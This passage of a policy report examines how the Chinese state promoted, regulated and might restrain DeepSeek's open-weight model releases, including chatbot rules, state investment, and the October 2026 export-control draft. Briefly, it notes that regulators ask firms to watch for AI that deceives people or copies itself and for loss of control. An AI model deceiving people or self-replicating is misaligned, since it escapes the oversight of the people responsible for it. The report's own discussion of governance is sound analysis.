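| 2027 | More than 70% take-up of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, and a much larger role for AI in public administration |
| 2030 | More than 90% take-up, with AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

According to CSET's summary, the policy particularly emphasises a flourishing open-source AI ecosystem. DeepSeek had already been publishing its weights for commercial and scientific reasons. The government now encouraged other developers to do the same, so publishing a capable model also contributed to national policy. The State Council listed "security and controllability" among the programme's guiding principles, so it was not telling developers to publish whatever they liked.

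The targets covered AI in general, and people in China had many models to choose from. More than 600 million of them were using generative AI by December 2025, up 142% from a year earlier, according to government figures reported by AP (2026). *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the commission in charge of the central state firms had by then held special meetings on "AI Plus" for two years running.

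### DeepSeek's official standing in 2026

DeepSeek remained in favour, but it was no longer the only AI developer with access to the premier. In January 2026 Li Qiang invited Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, to his annual meeting on the Government Work Report. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that Yan was only the second representative of an AI company to attend, after Liang. The guests that year also discussed the draft of the next five-year plan, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*.

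The state also became an investor in DeepSeek. The company had refused outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A national AI investment fund put in roughly 1 billion yuan. The fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights, although others, such as Tencent, invested much more, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter that draws on press reports.

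That arrangement gives the state a formal place in the company but very little voting power. At CIW's reported valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.3% of DeepSeek, while Liang controls roughly 84%, so the fund could not outvote him on whether to publish a model. Its vote matters more as a sign that the government considers DeepSeek important, and the government has other ways to influence a Chinese company. In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

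State money did not immediately end DeepSeek's release of open weights. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open-source, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which cites the state-owned news outlet Yicai. He saw no conflict between publishing models and making money from them.

The Chinese government also defended DeepSeek abroad. In October 2026 the United States banned its civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products, including products other companies had built with DeepSeek's models. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected the day after Bloomberg reported the ban, according to Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. They accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies, and the commerce ministry promised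 "all necessary measures" if the ban harmed China's interests.

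## Which Chinese bodies could restrain DeepSeek, and what they did

China's ministries defended DeepSeek abroad, but other parts of the Chinese state could restrain it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, could order changes to DeepSeek's chatbot or suspend it. Officials could also pressure the company's staff and investors, or tell it to keep a model's weights private. In 2025 the authorities controlled what public chatbots could say and reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, but there is no public sign that anyone tried to stop it from publishing weights. A legal check aimed at the weights of large models came only in October 2026, almost 21 months after R1's release.

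### The CAC's rules for public chatbots

China's main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. The provider must prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic hatred and harmful false information. If banned content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

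A company whose service can influence public opinion, as a popular chatbot can, must carry out a security assessment of the service and then file the details with the CAC. The assessment follows the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which cover the training data, the model and the safeguards around it. The CAC can refuse a filing, so the process works more like licensing than a formality. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. CAC teams also audited companies, focusing strongly on how often their models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

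Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required at least 96% of a company's training material to count as safe and its chatbot to refuse at least 95% of prompts likely to draw a banned answer. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft these requirements, so DeepSeek was advising on the rules for its own product.

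The technical requirements call for companies to watch for graver dangers, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment concentrates on political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. A chatbot could pass by refusing the listed questions, even if the underlying model could provide information about nerve agents.

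### Whether those rules cover published weights

The Interim Measures regulate generative AI services offered to the public in China. They exempt research and development, and companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. Uploading R1's files to Hugging Face does not fit that description well, because DeepSeek was publishing a model there, not running a chatbot for Chinese users. The rules do not require developers to test a model's weights for dangerous abilities before publishing them.

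A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on R1 has to follow China's rules for public chatbots. Those rules probably do not apply to a hospital in Chengdu that runs a private copy of R1 for its doctors, and they certainly do not apply to a laboratory in Toulouse that uses the model.

The rules still affect the weights somewhat, because a company that must keep its chatbot politically acceptable has a reason to train the model that way. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in when companies release them (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The CAC could in principle also push companies to train models to refuse requests about weapons, but those refusals would work only on people who don't modify the model.

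### Passports, investors and recruiters

In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave China without approval. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, The Information also reported that the government was directly involved in deciding who could invest in the company. Carnegie adds that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they met its managers and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.

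It is unclear whether DeepSeek's management or the government ordered the travel limits, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. DeepSeek reportedly said that some employees had information that could count as state secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that by May 2026 other private AI firms were asking top engineers for their passports too, and that it had become harder to tell company policy from state guidance.

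These controls protected China's lead over competitors but did not affect what someone could do with R1. Although DeepSeek gives its models away, R1's files do not include the company's training data, full code or engineers' experience, and a rival would want all three to build the next model.

### Replies to foreign bans, and guidance for officials

The foreign ministry treated DeepSeek only as a dispute with other countries. After South Korean and Australian bodies restricted the app in February 2025, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. He also accused other governments of stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

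Guo's statement did not address the Czech cyber-security agency's later complaint about China's intelligence law, because data that a company hands over as that law requires are not illegally collected. The statement was also about the app's users. The ministry does not regulate AI companies, so it could defend DeepSeek but could not promise anything about its models.

The CAC did become involved in how the state itself used AI. With the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, it issued the October 2025 guidelines, which warned government offices against indiscriminate adoption. They also forbid officials to enter state secrets into models that the state has not cleared to handle them. The guidelines instruct offices on leaks and mistakes at work, and place no duty on a developer that publishes weights.

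### Promises and advice on frontier risk

Before it released R1, DeepSeek signed a set of AI safety commitments. An industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published them in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek among the 17 signatories, along with Alibaba and Tencent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also counts 17, while Carnegie counts 16.

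The companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research, according to a summary of the text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). These commitments are voluntary, and the summary describes them as self-regulation. They closely resemble those that AI developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek may have tested R1 privately before releasing it a month after the commitments, but the safety results it eventually published date from April 2025.

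CAICT and its partners expanded the commitments in July 2025 to include preventing frontier AI risks and increasing international cooperation. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reports that CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. This could give companies a reason to keep their promises, because failing a public test would embarrass them in front of officials and customers, though they still cannot be fined for breaking them.

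Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Carnegie finds its claim to strong government support credible. An NDRC official spoke at its meeting in Shanghai that July. But CnAISDA is a network of research bodies, including CAICT, and has no power over companies. The UK's AISI has no such power either, but it tests models itself.

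TC260, the standards committee that works with the CAC, covered frontier risk in more detail. It published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 (TC260, 2024) and version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also identifies a risk that flaws in an open-source base model will pass to the many products built on it. The framework is guidance for companies and regulators, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. It could still matter later, because Chinese regulators often turn such documents into technical standards and judge companies against them.

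### Swings between growth and control

Carnegie explains Chinese AI policy as a cycle. When the leadership believes China is behind in technology and the economy is weak, it loosens the rules to encourage growth, and when it feels strong it tightens them.

Between 2020 and 2022 the economy recovered quickly from the first lockdowns and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. The CAC wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, while other regulators punished large technology companies. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind, at a time when growth was slow. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that companies guarantee that all their training data and everything their models produced were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final Interim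 Measures that July were much milder. The NDRC was the second body to sign them, after the CAC, and that position is a sign of influence in China's bureaucracy.

R1 upset this pattern because it restored the leadership's confidence while the economy remained weak. In the first quarter of 2025, venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups was down by almost half from a year earlier. Carnegie therefore expected the state to be torn between tighter control and faster adoption. That fits what happened to DeepSeek. Local governments adopted its model while officials took a closer interest in the company's staff and investors. But a theory that allows for both is hard to disprove, and Carnegie bases it on only three earlier periods.

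We can also learn little about frontier risk from the cycle, because for most of the period "control" meant control of information and of powerful companies. Carnegie does see growing concern about catastrophic risks, first among scientists close to the government and then in Xi Jinping's warning to the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks. It also suggests that the CAC could relax about chatbots because each answer goes to one user, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does less damage than a social media post that millions share.

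### Why Beijing let the weights go

Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, through legal or other means. He concludes that officials did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Chinese censors already watch the platforms that dissidents would need in order to reach a large audience, so a downloaded model does little to threaten party rule. China was badly exposed to hacking before these models existed, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, officials might remove the dangerous material from its training data instead of banning its release. Because American models are about six months ahead, Chinese officials may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first.

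That last expectation is reasonable for loss of control, which could happen as soon as a company trains a sufficiently capable model. It is less reasonable for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist group blocked by American safeguards might get its first real help from a Chinese open-weight model.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, emphasise what China gains from open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the country had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing the weights lets developers everywhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Banks, ministries and the army can also run the models offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. In this sense, open weights serve national security as Beijing understands it.

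An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changed little because most people lacked the computing power to use them dangerously. But the low cost of AISI's simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro showed that a single attack does not require the large amount of hardware needed to run a large model for millions of customers.

Chinese scholars have proposed stricter rules. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting open-source AI by sensitivity. Under this system, developers would file basic models with a regulator, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would in principle not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed banning the publication of any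 weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August.

### The export controls proposed in October 2026

By then the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, Reuters reported in July. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026).

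On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies can't export or need a licence to export. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), required companies from that day to register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, and invited comments until 15 November.

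ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence for a large model if it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or is among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance, safety or number of requests. The requirement would cover the weights as well as private source code and training methods.

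R1 would have been far below the numerical limits, with roughly a twenty-ninth of the training computation limit and a third of the parameter limit. None of DeepSeek's later models exceeds 2 trillion parameters either. R1 might well have met the top-ten test in January 2025, but the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use, and rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk also expects developers to be tempted to design models just under the parameter limit, or to publish larger ones before the rules become final.

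How China's export rules apply to a model depends largely on how it leaves the country. A MOFCOM spokesperson explained how the rules treat each route in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an app, a website or an API | No export licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence, issued almost at once |
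| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| A foreign customer installs it on its own servers | Export licence needed |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The draft is therefore less strict about publishing weights openly than about delivering them to one foreign customer. This makes some sense for protecting commercial secrets and bargaining power, because MOFCOM can still decide who receives private technology. But open publication should face the stricter rule when the concern is weapons or cyber-attacks, because a known customer is easier to check than everyone on the internet.

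Frontier risk was nevertheless among the official reasons. The spokesperson said that AI able to write and disguise malicious code could harm national and common security if non-state groups obtained it, and that the restrictions should keep AI under human control. The draft would ban exports of such technology when it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the prohibited AI technologies, none of which concerns help with biological or chemical weapons. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to a general model with many abilities besides hacking.

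#### DeepSeek's registration

On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, which is probably an overstatement. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that temporary registration is separate from a licence and mainly lets the government see what companies are exporting.

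MiniMax confirmed its registration, which covered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. For DeepSeek, the public evidence is the state media post, which named no model versions or destination countries, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Even so, DeepSeek apparently had to tell a ministry about its plans for publishing models, which no known rule had required when it released R1. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal on 3 December.

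#### More cautious releases

That autumn, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models, Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. In early November the NDRC announced that it was speeding up safety standards for developers.

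The government's signals may have caused some of this, but cannot explain all of it. Zhipu had already reviewed GLM-5.3's security before publishing its weights in August, and Webster attributes an earlier decision by Alibaba to withhold a model to business reasons. Companies had also seen how their models could be misused. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, though Ding and Anderson do not report how much the model contributed.

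### One owner or only advisers

On one reading, the party-state was responsible for every risk from R1 and chose to promote the model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the CAC. If so, the leadership did not need a special law to stop DeepSeek. The October announcement supports this reading, because the ministries imposed registration on the day they published it. If officials can act that quickly, their silence when R1 was released in January 2025 suggests that they consented to the release.

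But consent implies that someone considered the danger, and there is no public evidence of that for R1. Webster infers that officials judged the later releases acceptable, but they may have let the models through because no one had the job of checking them. The alternative reading is that the CAC was responsible for political content, and security and provincial officials for technological secrets, while frontier risk had only advisers. CnAISDA could study that risk, CAICT could collect promises about it and TC260 could write guidance on it, but developers didn't need approval from any of them to release a model.

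This second reading fits the public record better. The state had the power to stop DeepSeek, but no known rule required any named body to check R1's weights. The evidence is limited, because Chinese officials can examine a model or warn a company without announcing it, and Liang met the premier on the day of R1's release.

MOFCOM now comes closest to being the Chinese body responsible for frontier AI risk, because it has a legal power over model weights and has named misuse and loss of control among its reasons for using it. Under its published plans, it could issue an automatic licence without anyone having tested the model for dangerous abilities. If the final rules keep that arrangement, DeepSeek could publish a model above the thresholds almost as soon as it applied, and the company's own committee would decide whether the weights were too dangerous to release.
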